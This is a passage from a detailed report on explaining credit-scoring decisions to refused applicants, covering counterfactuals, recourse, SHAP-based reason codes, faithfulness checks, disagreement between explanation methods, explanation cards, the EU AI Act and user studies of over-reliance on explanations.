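If the bank's customers have mostly lived at their addresses for similar lengths of time, the software recommends a higher income. If those lengths vary a lot, it recommends staying longer at her current address. With a deviation of two years, all three changes tie, but if the differences are squared, the software recommends the mixed option. None of these recommendations reflects how hard it would be for her to earn another 20 thousand. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) criticises the assumption behind them, that the distribution of the training data is enough to make different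 facts comparable.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the distance measure. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, and searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search changed one student's grade average from 3.7 to −1.6. With the formula above, it changed only her exam score.

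For the two Black students among the five examples, the suggested change included being white, which showed that the model's predictions for them depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race had no effect, because each counterfactual reveals only some of the facts that affect a prediction. A bank could therefore run the search twice, once with every input free to change, as its own check for discrimination, and once with only the changes it is willing to put in a letter.

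### Recourse

The second search needs a list of what people can change. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change the model's decision by altering inputs that are within their control. Their software solves this problem:

minimise cost(a), such that f(x + a) means approval and a is in A(x)

Here a is the action, or set of changes, and A(x) is the set of actions open to this person. Staff can specify that age doesn't change, that education can only increase, and that the number of credit cards must be a whole number. The software then either finds the easiest action or proves that none exists. To offer alternatives, it excludes the combination of inputs it just changed and searches again. Ustun and colleagues call the resulting list a "flipset".

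The proof that no action exists is valuable because an ordinary search can miss actions that do exist. The proof works only for models that add up weighted inputs, or that staff can rewrite in that form. For other models, Ustun and colleagues suggest a local approximation like the one LIME uses, but this may find actions and cannot prove that there are none.

The program measures the difficulty of a change in percentiles, so moving from the median income to the 60th percentile has a difficulty of 10. By default, a percentile counts the same for every input, which assumes that all inputs are equally hard to change. An expert can adjust these weights, but the program also runs if nobody does.

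Even a carefully specified list can produce strange advice. One flipset in the paper, for a 28-year-old refused credit, includes making one payment 60 to 89 days late, when the applicant had made none that late before. The researchers had treated every input except age and number of dependants as open to change, and the model apparently counted the late payment in the applicant's favour. Another flipset includes getting a telephone. A hypothetical flipset at the start of the paper includes opening a savings account and a retirement account, both of which the bank might sell. Someone with no stake in sales should decide whether to include those suggestions in the letter.

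The same software can help a bank before it has refused anyone. Ustun and colleagues trained several versions of a model on records of 30,000 credit card customers, varying a setting that makes the model use fewer inputs. The error rate hardly changed, but the median change people needed to make to qualify nearly doubled, from 20 percentiles to 39, and some people could no longer qualify whatever they changed. The cause was an input recording whether a person had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. The researchers suggest asking instead whether the person has defaulted recently, which would help refused customers more than rewording their letters.

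### Choosing which change to report

The applicant's three options look like alternatives, but two of them are stages of the same future. Time at the address rises by itself if she stays, so the income she needs falls by 5 thousand each year:

| Years at the address | Income needed, in thousands |
|---|---|
| 2 (today) | 50 |
| 3 | 45 |
| 4 | 40 |
| 5 | 35 |
| 6 | 30 |

The opposite happens if she moves. Suppose the letter tells her that an income of 50 thousand would have been enough, and she moves to another town for a job that pays exactly that. Her time at her address drops to zero, so she scores 50 and the bank refuses her again. The letter was accurate, but only on the assumption that her address would stay the same.

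Wachter and colleagues left such connections out because models of cause and effect are difficult to build and explain. They also point out that treating facts as independent is reasonable when the reader is looking for errors in her file. Independence is a poor assumption for advice, since people can rarely change one part of their lives without affecting others.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the organisation state what the applicant may safely infer from an explanation. In one example, a bank tells a 32-year-old to increase her account balance from 4,000 to 14,000 dollars. She plans to save for two years, assuming that being 34 by then won't matter and that saving more than 14,000 can't hurt. With a complex model, either assumption may be false. A sample card for another applicant lists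 which facts must stay the same, which make no difference, and which might change the result.

For the invented bank, a short rule would do: state the income needed today, state when the applicant would qualify on her present income, and warn her about moving. The letter could then say:

> If you applied today, you would need an income of 50 thousand. The required income falls by 5 thousand for each further year at your current address, so on your present income you would qualify after four more years. If you move, your time at the address restarts from zero.

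No search program would produce this on its own, because someone has to think of accounting for the passage of time and for people moving for work. Staff with an unreadable model could then get the figures by running the search for several future dates. A written rule also limits the bank's freedom. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* warns that such explanations otherwise give decision makers unchecked power.

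### From attributions to reason codes

Lenders that send thousands of refusals usually use reason codes, short labels that each stand for a standard phrase. The American lending company Upstart describes its procedure in *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*. The company adds up the SHAP values of inputs that represent similar concepts, ranks the groups by how much they hurt the applicant, and uses the top groups as reasons. Each reason also states in which direction a fact counted against the applicant.

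Suppose another lender's model returns the following attributions for a refused customer.

| Input | Attribution | Group | Group total | Standard phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | Income | −10 | Income too low for the amount requested |
| Card balance | −6 | Card debt | −14 in all | Too much owed on credit cards |
| Share of card limit used | −5 | Card debt | (included above) | (same phrase) |
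| Number of cards | −3 | Card debt | (included above) | (same phrase) |
| Years at address | −8 | Residence | −8 | Time at current address too short |
| Years since first loan | +4 | Credit history | +4 | None, because it helped |

When the inputs are ranked separately, the customer's main reason is her income, followed by her address, and her cards come third at best. Grouping the inputs moves card debt to first place. This seems right here, because the three card inputs describe one problem that the letter would otherwise understate. But whoever defines the groups can move a reason up the list by merging inputs or down by splitting them, so the bank should settle the groups before it sees any results.

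Adding up the points for each input in a group can also give a different result from treating the group as one input. For example, a bank's model might deduct 12 points only from people who have a low income, a recent move and a new job. SHAP attributes 4 points to each fact. If the bank then adds the move and the job together as "stability", that group gets 8 points and income gets 4. If it instead sets up the software to treat the move and the job as one input, the group and income get 6 points each. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out that the two calculations do not generally agree. The second is easier to defend because the result does not depend on how many database fields are used for a single idea.

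The number of reasons also needs a rule. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines an American bank's proposed procedure, which fills a notice of fixed length with the facts that have the largest average contributions. A fixed length can force the bank to include facts that did not hurt the applicant. When the simulated applicant with the late payment was compared with the random group of applicants who narrowly passed, only two groups of facts counted against her, so a notice with four reasons would have listed two that helped her. A better rule sets a maximum number of reasons and a minimum contribution for each.

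Her second reason, the age of her credit history (0.40), shows how a correct attribution can turn into a false explanation. Her oldest account was more than 24 years old, against an average of under 7 in the comparison group. This long history counted against her because the researchers had deliberately built a risk formula in which a young credit history lowers the risk for people who use a lot of their credit. A lookup table with one phrase per input, such as "length of credit history", would have misled her, because most readers would take that phrase to mean that her history was too short.

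Upstart's information on direction should catch that mistake, but the bank's letter would then tell a customer that she has been borrowing for too long. A bank can avoid such letters by building its model with monotonic constraints, which stop the score from falling when a fact such as income improves. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) tested neural networks and tree-based models with and without these constraints. The unconstrained models all produced nonsensical explanations that could harm consumers who acted on them, while the constrained ones produced logical reasons that consumers could use. Before imposing a constraint, the bank has to decide which direction counts as an improvement for each input, such as whether a longer credit history should help or hurt. It also needs to decide this before it writes the phrase for that input.

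## Checking that the reasons are true to the model

Interpretability software may miscalculate the attributions, or it may calculate them correctly and still give a refused applicant a false idea of how the model works. A bank can check for both faults before it sends any letters, mostly by running the model again on altered applications.

### Four checks

| Check | Question | How staff measure it | Warning sign |
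|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the explanation match what the model does? | Replace the facts it names and run the model again | Another fact changes the score more than the stated main reason |
| Stability | Would a nearly identical applicant get nearly the same reasons? | Change the facts slightly and compare the explanations | The reasons change although the score hardly does |
| Agreement | Do different methods name the same reasons? | Compare their top reasons, the order and the direction | A difference that nobody can account for |
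| Lasting validity | Does a counterfactual still work after other facts have changed? | Make the suggested change, vary the other facts and count the approvals | An ordinary event, such as a birthday, reverses the result |

The bank's draft requirement is that at least 198 of 200 letters a month give the reasons in the right order, so staff need a way to determine that order. If the model is unreadable, the bank's written rules can define it, for example as the order of the Shapley values against a stated reference group. Staff can check the software's estimates of these values by doing the full calculation for some letters. If the bank has sorted its inputs into ten groups, each letter takes 1,024 scores per reference customer. With 50 reference customers, 200 letters take about 10 million scores, which is practical for many models.

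The full calculation confirms only the arithmetic. A more direct test is to replace the applicant's facts, one at a time, with those of a typical approved customer and see how much her score rises. The applicant has an income of 30 thousand and two years at her address, and she scored 28. The typical approved customer has an income of 45 thousand and six years at one address. With six years at her address she would score 60, a gain of 32, and with an income of 45 thousand she would score 55, a gain of 27. A letter that lists her time at the address as the first reason therefore passes the test.

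Other tests of faithfulness measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. In *Position*, a paper on the weak foundations of explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) mention tests that scramble the model's internal numbers and tests that retrain it. In a retraining test, developers remove the inputs that the explanation ranked highest, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. This is a poor test for a refusal letter because the new model can rely on different inputs. Without the time at the address, it might use the length of the customer's electricity contract and do just as well. Her time at the address would then look unimportant, although the model that refused her relied on it.

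Reasons that differ sharply between similar applicants can still be true to the model. Take two applicants to the invented bank, both with two years at their address, one earning 34 thousand and the other 35 thousand. Compared with the average applicant (40 thousand and three years), SHAP attributes −12 to income and −11 to the address for the first applicant, and −5 to each for the second. The reasons change abruptly because the score does, as the 12-point deduction stops at 35 thousand. An explanation that stayed the same would be false. Staff should worry when the reasons change abruptly but the score doesn't, or when the software gives different reasons for the same file on different days. LIME can do this because it draws its altered copies at random.

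The counterfactual income of 50 thousand gives the applicant exactly 60 points, which is the threshold for the loan. One more year at her address would raise her score to 65, but one year fewer would lower it to 55 and she would lose the loan. A search for the smallest change tends to stop at the threshold, so its advice leaves no margin for changes in her other details.

### When methods disagree

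Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the person. They did not mind differences in the raw numbers, which 24 of them considered not directly comparable.

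The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The simplest compares two lists of the k most important inputs:

feature agreement = number of inputs on both lists ÷ k

Suppose one method's top three inputs are income, card debt and address, in that order, and another's are income, address and number of loans. Feature agreement is 2/3, because two of the three inputs appear in both lists. Rank agreement counts only inputs in the same position, so it is 1/3, because only income matches. Stricter measures also require the inputs to have the same direction of effect, and two other measures compare the order of any inputs the user selects.

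Krishna's team applied six methods, including LIME and SHAP, to several kinds of model. The methods disagreed more on the records of 1,000 German loan applicants, which had 20 inputs each, than on those of 4,937 American defendants, which had seven. They disagreed at least as much on a neural network as on logistic regression. On news articles, two methods usually gave fewer than a tenth of the top words the same rank. But LIME and SHAP largely agreed when they rated the same marked regions of photographs, with a rank agreement of 0.85.

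Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. One method in the study, the gradient, measures how fast the score rises with each input. For the invented bank's applicant, that is 1 point per thousand of income and 5 points per year at the address, so the address comes first. Another method multiplies the gradient by the input's value, which gives 30 for income and 10 for the address, so income comes first. Both calculations are exact. The two methods consistently showed strong disagreement on the defendants' records, and a bank that saw such a result would need to establish which of the two measures its letter reports before deciding that one method was wrong.

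Practitioners rarely use a measure such as fidelity to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions. When the two explanations disagreed and one came from SHAP, participants chose SHAP 66.7% of the time. Some preferred a method for its theory or because its paper was more recent, and others picked the explanation that matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is dangerous in lending, because an explanation that matches a loan officer's expectations is the least likely to reveal that the model is doing something strange. Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and only two proposed using a measure such as fidelity. The often-repeated finding that 86%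 of practitioners have no principled method therefore comes from 12 of these 14 people.

Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it more often, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. They can then adjust how much the methods disagree. A bank that does this may face fewer questions about conflicting explanations, but the agreement is no longer independent evidence that the reasons are right, because the model was trained to produce it.

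*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This is because several equally good models can rely on different inputs. Suppose the bank retrains its model every month. In March the model relies mainly on time at the address, and in April mainly on the electricity contract, with the same accuracy. A faithful ranking of the inputs would have to change between the two months, so it could not be stable. The bank can avoid this conflict by leaving the two inputs unranked and reporting them together as "length of residence". The ranking is then incomplete, but the applicant loses very little.

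### What an attribution can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that when an applicant reads that her income counted against her, her probable conclusion that earning more would help can be no better than a guess. The main theorem covers any method, including SHAP, that has two properties. The first is that the attributions add up to the gap between the person's score and the average reference score. The second is that if the model adds up a separate effect for each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own effect.

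Two small models show the problem. Each uses only income, and the reference customer earns 40 thousand.

| Income in thousands | Score under model A | Score under model B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (the applicant) | 30 | 30 |
| 35 | 35 | 25 |
| 40 (the reference customer) | 40 | 40 |

SHAP attributes −10 to her income under both models, because it compares her score only with the reference customer's. A rise of 5 thousand would help her under model A and hurt her under model B. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, some model combines the two, provided the models under consideration are flexible enough. Neural networks of moderate size are. Someone who has only the attribution and wants to tell A-type models from B-type models therefore faces this limit:

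share of A-type models recognised + share of B-type models recognised ≤ 1

The shares are for the worst case of each type, and tossing a coin already achieves ½ + ½.

The researchers also ran experiments, since real models are not built to be worst cases. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets. For each, they trained ten neural networks and selected 20 cases. To find an input's true effect, they varied that input alone, usually by up to 10% of its range, and observed the output. They then tested whether one could tell from the attributions if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but nobody could have known in advance when.

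This is a serious problem for advice but a much smaller one for a statement of reasons. The statement "Your income accounts for 21 of the 47 points between you and our typical customer" remains true whatever the model would do at an income of 35 thousand. A bank should therefore test a suggestion on the model if it derives that suggestion from an attribution.

Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend repeated testing. Suppose staff want to know whether a model reacts to one fact, and a reaction would show for at least a tenth of the values they might try. With 22 random tries, they would have about a 90% chance of finding it (1 − 0.9²²). Testing many facts in combination takes far more runs, roughly 20,000 in the researchers' example with ten inputs.

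In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked more broadly whether an explanation adds anything to what a person already knows about the model. They start with all the models of a given kind that would produce the applicant's score, then keep only those that would also produce her explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original set, which they measure by how well the models in each set can fit random answers.

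By that standard, SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees but not about trees of unlimited depth. Counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth functions unless there is a known limit on how fast the score can change. The supplier could also guarantee that an explanation holds for a whole region around the applicant. The researchers call current explanations of single decisions "meaningless" without such assurances.

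If a bank truthfully tells a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of 50 thousand and everything else unchanged, she learns something about her case. But she still doesn't know what would happen at 51 thousand, or a year later. This gap matters a great deal in practice, because she can't reapply with exactly 20 thousand more in income and nothing else changed.

### When the bank has an interest in the answer

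The lack of a single correct explanation causes more trouble when the person explaining wants to avoid a complaint. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this is often the case when a lender refuses an applicant. The lender wants an accurate model and explanations that nobody can contest. Because several explanations are defensible, it can choose a convenient one, even without targeting any particular explanation method. In general, whoever controls a model can also influence the explanations people receive.

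None of the four checks protects an applicant from this if the bank chooses the settings after seeing the results. Fixing the settings in writing beforehand helps only if someone can verify that the bank used them. A supervisor could therefore require the bank to keep a copy of each version of the model, so that an outsider could recompute the reasons in any letter.

### Commercial tools on real credit data

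The largest practical test in lending comes from FinRegLab, an American non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) gave seven technology companies the same credit models and compared the companies' diagnostic tools with open-source ones. The models ranged from logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The data came from a credit bureau and represented consumers across the United States from 2009 to 2017.

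The researchers judged the tools on three qualities: fidelity (whether a tool finds the inputs that really relate to a prediction), consistency (whether tools identify the same inputs) and usability (whether the information helps someone do a task). They examined these separately for refusal notices, discrimination and managing model risk. In every area some tools found relevant information, but no tool or approach was best at everything. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary of the project, expresses "cautious optimism".

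This is better evidence for a bank than experiments on defendants or photographs, because the data and tasks resemble the bank's own. It doesn't show which product the bank should buy, and the researchers did not intend it to. The credit bureau made the researchers hide some descriptions of the inputs from the companies, so the companies could not use their knowledge of lending as fully as they would with a real client. JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard centre were among the project's funders, and both have an interest in the subject.

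A bank can easily test a supplier's software by running it first on the bank's old scorecard, because staff already know the correct reasons for the scorecard's decisions and can count the software's mistakes. Software that explains the scorecard incorrectly should not be used to explain a model made of 500 decision trees, though passing this test is only a minimum requirement.

### The case for using the tools anyway

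Most of these criticisms are weak when the model is simple. If a model adds up a separate effect for each input, SHAP recovers those effects exactly, even if they are curved. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the local methods did better on tabular data because the models can be quite simple. The bank needs the software less in these cases, but it is still convenient for producing thousands of explanations. A complex model may also behave simply enough among the people a bank lends to.

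Developers can also use explanations that are sometimes wrong, because they can test them. A developer who learns that a program seems to classify posts by the word "Posting" can remove the word and check whether the classification changes. If the explanation was false, the developer has lost an afternoon. An applicant can't run the model, so a false explanation may lead her to spend years on the wrong change. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* likewise treats explanations as signals to use alongside other methods of debugging and validation.

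Practitioners who use the tools mostly like them. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% said explanations had helped significantly and 32.4% said moderately. People who found explanations useless may have been less likely to answer. Earlier research also found that data scientists can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

### Explanation cards

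Günther and colleagues designed their explanation cards in response to their own theorems. Software computes how far the explanation holds, and people write a text that states the limits in ordinary language. To design a card, they begin with three assumptions that a refused applicant is likely to make:

- More of the same change also works. In symbols, f(x′ + λ in one input) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0, where f is the score, x′ the changed facts and t the threshold.
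- The advice survives other changes. There are lower and upper limits around x′, for every input, between which the score always reaches t.
- People like her would get the same advice. There are limits around her present facts x between which everyone is refused and would be approved after the same change.

The invented bank's advice to earn 50 thousand satisfies only the first of these conditions. It brings the applicant's score to exactly 60, so any drop would lose her the loan, and someone with the same two years and an income of 29 thousand would still fail after the same rise of 20 thousand. If the letter named 55 thousand instead, the applicant would score 65 and could have almost a year less at her address and still get the loan. The researchers prove that a counterfactual that meets either the second or the third condition is informative in their sense, while meeting the first alone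 isn't enough.

Their main example uses a decision tree trained on old German credit records. An applicant with no savings is refused and advised to open a savings account with 100 marks. According to the card, any larger amount would also work, but only if she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. Refused applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and little in savings would get the same advice.

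The warning about the checking account may be the most useful line on the card. Few applicants would guess that opening one could lose them the loan, and a bank that had to print the warning would probably want to know why its model behaved this way. A second card, for a model that predicts income, advises someone to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week, but warns that the advice fails if her education goes beyond a master's. A bank that sees a card like this should consider repairing the model before improving the card's wording.

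The cards for SHAP are harder to read. They show a doctor how a patient's attributions compare with those of 50 similar patients. In one case, the attribution to age rose with age while the patient's predicted risk of heart disease fell, because the attributions to other facts also changed. The card therefore adds two lines marking how far the prediction could move if age changed. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not read the attributions as the effect of age.

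One of the supporting guarantees weakens quickly as the number of inputs, d, grows. If each attribution varies by at most ε for reasons other than its own input, a sum of separate effects approximates the model with an average squared error of at most d² × ε. With ε at 0.0001, the limit is 0.01 for ten inputs but 9 for 300 inputs, which is too large to be useful for a score between 0 and 1.

The evidence for the cards consists of proofs and worked examples. The researchers leave it to later studies to test whether applicants understand the cards or draw fewer false conclusions. The credit example is also unusually easy to compute, because every result of a single decision tree comes with a list of limits that the software can copy. A model made of hundreds of trees has no such list. Its supplier could propose limits and test them with random cases. If 300 cases drawn from within the limits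 all lead to approval, the supplier can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such cases would not be approved. This test is weaker than a proof, but an auditor with access to the model can repeat it.

### Scoring methods against the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, suppliers of stand-alone high-risk systems will have to give deployers the information they need to interpret the systems' output. Article 86 also entitles people to "clear and meaningful" explanations of such a system's role in certain decisions, unless other EU law already gives them that right. In 2025 Günther and colleagues found it hard to imagine that explanations of single decisions, in their current form, could meet the Act's demands. They now argue that cards could help.

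*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* is more favourable to the existing software and ranks SHAP highest for Article 86. The researchers rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on several properties. The table shows four of them, including Anchors and DiCE. Anchors looks for a short if-then rule that nearly always leads to the same result, and DiCE searches for several different counterfactuals. The last column is calculated with the paper's formula.

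| Method | Names only facts that matter | Misses none that matter | Stability | Resistance to manipulation | Brevity | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

The formula averages faithfulness (the first two ratings), robustness (the next two, with manipulation at half weight) and brevity, each as a share of 5. For SHAP, the result is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.80.

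The result depends heavily on SHAP's two ratings of 5, which refer to exact calculation, not the estimates most software produces. If both ratings fell to 3, SHAP would score 0.67 and drop just behind Anchors. The ranking didn't change when the researchers tested different legal weights, but the ratings themselves were a matter of judgement. ChatGPT drafted them from the literature, and the researchers revised every one. A bank can use the table to rule out a method with obvious weaknesses, such as LIME's instability, but it can't use SHAP's 0.80 as a reason to skip its own tests.

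### How often anyone checks

Few developers of explanation methods define precisely what makes a good explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined their goal. Just over half claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% included a study with users. The researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between new methods and formal definitions is far too large to be a counting error.

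The paper calls for the field to give definitions and tests a higher priority, without stopping work on new methods. One objection is that deep learning also advanced for years without much theory. The paper replies that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because everyone could see predictions improving, whereas nobody can yet say whether this year's explanations are better than last year's. Its authors include Cynthia Rudin, who has long opposed explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions, but also people who have spent years developing explanation methods.

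Their survey of practitioners found the same gap in practice. More than half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29.4% because it had rigorous research behind it. Eight of the 34 had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it, and 15 said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem. A bank has an easier task than the research field, because it needs a definition that suits only the sentence it is about to send, rather than every model and reader. Staff can test a claim such as "you would have qualified with an income of 55 thousand" in seconds.

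## Finding out whether people can use the explanation

Even when the invented bank has checked that its letter is true, it doesn't know whether the applicant can use it. To find out, staff have to put the letter in front of people like her. Experiments on readers measure three outcomes, which are easy to confuse:

- Feeling informed: the reader says that she understands the decision, trusts the model or likes the explanation.
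- Understanding: she answers questions about the decision correctly.
- Acting better: an applicant gets a wrong record corrected or chooses a plan that leads to a loan, or a loan officer makes fewer bad decisions.

Explanations often improve the first outcome without improving the other two.

### Data scientists

Even people who build models misread explanations of them. In 2020 Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use interpretability tools and surveyed 197. According to *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021), they found that data scientists at a large technology company trusted the tools too much, misused them, and generally could not explain what the charts showed. The untested explanations in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that this excessive trust has continued. A developer's approval is therefore weak evidence that the reasons given in a letter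 are right.

### Fraud analysts

A bank may also show explanations to its loan officers, hoping they will catch the model's mistakes. The main danger is over-reliance, which means following the model when it is wrong.

The most realistic tests come from an online retailer whose model scores payments for the risk of fraud. Software handles the clear cases and professional analysts decide the uncertain ones. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) gave three of these analysts 1,300 past transactions, half of them fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally the score with the six facts that had affected it most. Three programs were used in turn to supply those facts: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which works on models built from decision trees.

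Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three people under more realistic conditions. They kept fraud at its real rate of 15% and let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They also measured lost revenue, because a missed fraud costs the retailer more than a blocked sale. A missed $100 fraud counted as a $300 loss, and a blocked honest purchase of $100 counted as an $80 loss, since some customers pay another way and most come back. In one placebo condition the analysts saw facts picked at random, and in another they saw useless facts, such as the seconds on the transaction's time stamp.

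| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Seconds per decision | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 62% | 60 | 77% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 60% | 46 | 82% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With LIME | 59% | 50 | 83% | 11.6% | 58 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 57% | 43 | 81% | 10.0% | 66 |
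| With random facts | – | – | 83% | 9.0% | 56 |
| With useless facts | – | – | 81% | 9.7% | 62 |

In the first experiment, the score lowered the analysts' accuracy to about that of a coin toss, perhaps because the model's predictions for these transactions were uncertain. Adding explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but the gain over the score alone was small enough to be due to chance. Amarasinghe's team says the earlier study found that explanations significantly improved accuracy, but the earlier paper reports no significant improvement, so the two experiments disagree less than that account suggests.

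In the second experiment, explanations did not significantly change lost revenue or accuracy. Accuracy is a poor measure here because an analyst who approved every transaction would have been right about 85% of the time. SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per transaction and TreeInterpreter by about 14, but the share of decisions they said they were sure of rose by more than 10 percentage points. The analysts rated the placebo explanations much lower than the real ones, but lost the retailer about as much money with either.

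Only three analysts took part, though they were all the analysts the retailer had for this work. They saw the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, so practice may account for some of the differences in speed. In interviews, they asked instead for a screen that used the explanation to bring the relevant information forward, and for some sign of how the highlighted facts had matched past decisions.

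### The average across experiments

Most experiments use larger groups and simpler tasks. Amarasinghe et al. object that widely cited experiments, including those by Bansal et al. and Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., replace real work with tasks such as answering exam questions or estimating house prices.

A 2022 meta-analysis could combine only nine articles and found a small benefit that might have been due to chance. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 27 articles. All of them covered tasks with right and wrong answers, and the measure was the share people got right. Haag expressed each gain in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's results vary.

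| Comparison | Gain | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction and explanation, against prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the benefit comes from the prediction. With a gain of 0.09, the average person who has an explanation does better than about 54% of those who have only the prediction. If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, the explanation adds less than one right answer in 100. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the weaker studies reported larger gains. When Haag dropped the four studies with a high risk of bias, the average gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

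Feature attributions gained 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but chance could easily explain these differences. A bank therefore can't solve the problem by switching types of explanation. Haag suspects that the fit between explanation and task matters more. In one study he cites, on classifying medical images, explanations of why the model gave its answer took less effort to use and led to better results than fuller ones. In another, on investment, similar explanations changed which information people attended to and sometimes made their decisions worse.

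We can learn little about refusal letters from these averages. A loan officer with a prediction already has an answer she can copy, and the explanation can only help her decide when to reject it. A refused applicant has a different task, such as finding a mistake or planning the next two years. Haag also left out studies that gave people explanations after one task to help them with later ones, which is closer to the applicant's situation.

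### Why a satisfying explanation can be worse than none

An applicant who gets no reasons at least knows she lacks them, and may ring the bank. A letter that tells her nothing useful but leaves her feeling fully informed gives her less cause to ask.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) produced this effect deliberately in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. Their model predicted that every Black male law graduate would fail the bar exam and that every other graduate would pass. Because most candidates in the data had passed, the model was still 93.7% accurate, although predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate.

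The researchers divided 83 people into three groups and had each person judge eight candidates while seeing the model's predictions. The first group saw the candidate's profile and a note on who had developed the model. The second also saw accuracy figures. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's marks and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information shown was true, but none of it revealed the rule.

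The people who saw the most agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. Of their mistakes, 89.3% came from following the model, compared with 75.3% for the others. They were also more satisfied with the explanation, and they trusted the model more than the group that saw the least. In the group that saw the least, 12 of 28 people raised a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either other group. Nobody in any group worked out the rule.

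The groups were small, and three of the four questions about fairness showed no significant difference. People who saw more information rated the model as fairer on race, but not clearly fairer on gender or overall. The result on agreement is harder to dismiss. A bank could easily send a letter like the fullest screen, with the size of its database, the model's accuracy and a chart of the applicant's finances, and the whole letter would pass a check for faithfulness.

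*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested explanations that people could explore through a chat. People who trusted the system and felt they understood it relied on it more, which partly explained why over-reliance grew. Those who trusted it more were also more likely to give up a correct answer when the system disagreed. But people who scored higher on a test of which facts mattered to the system made better decisions with it. These are correlations, so better decision-makers may have learned more from the chat. They still suggest that a bank should test what readers know and give little weight to how well informed they feel.

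### Noticing discrimination

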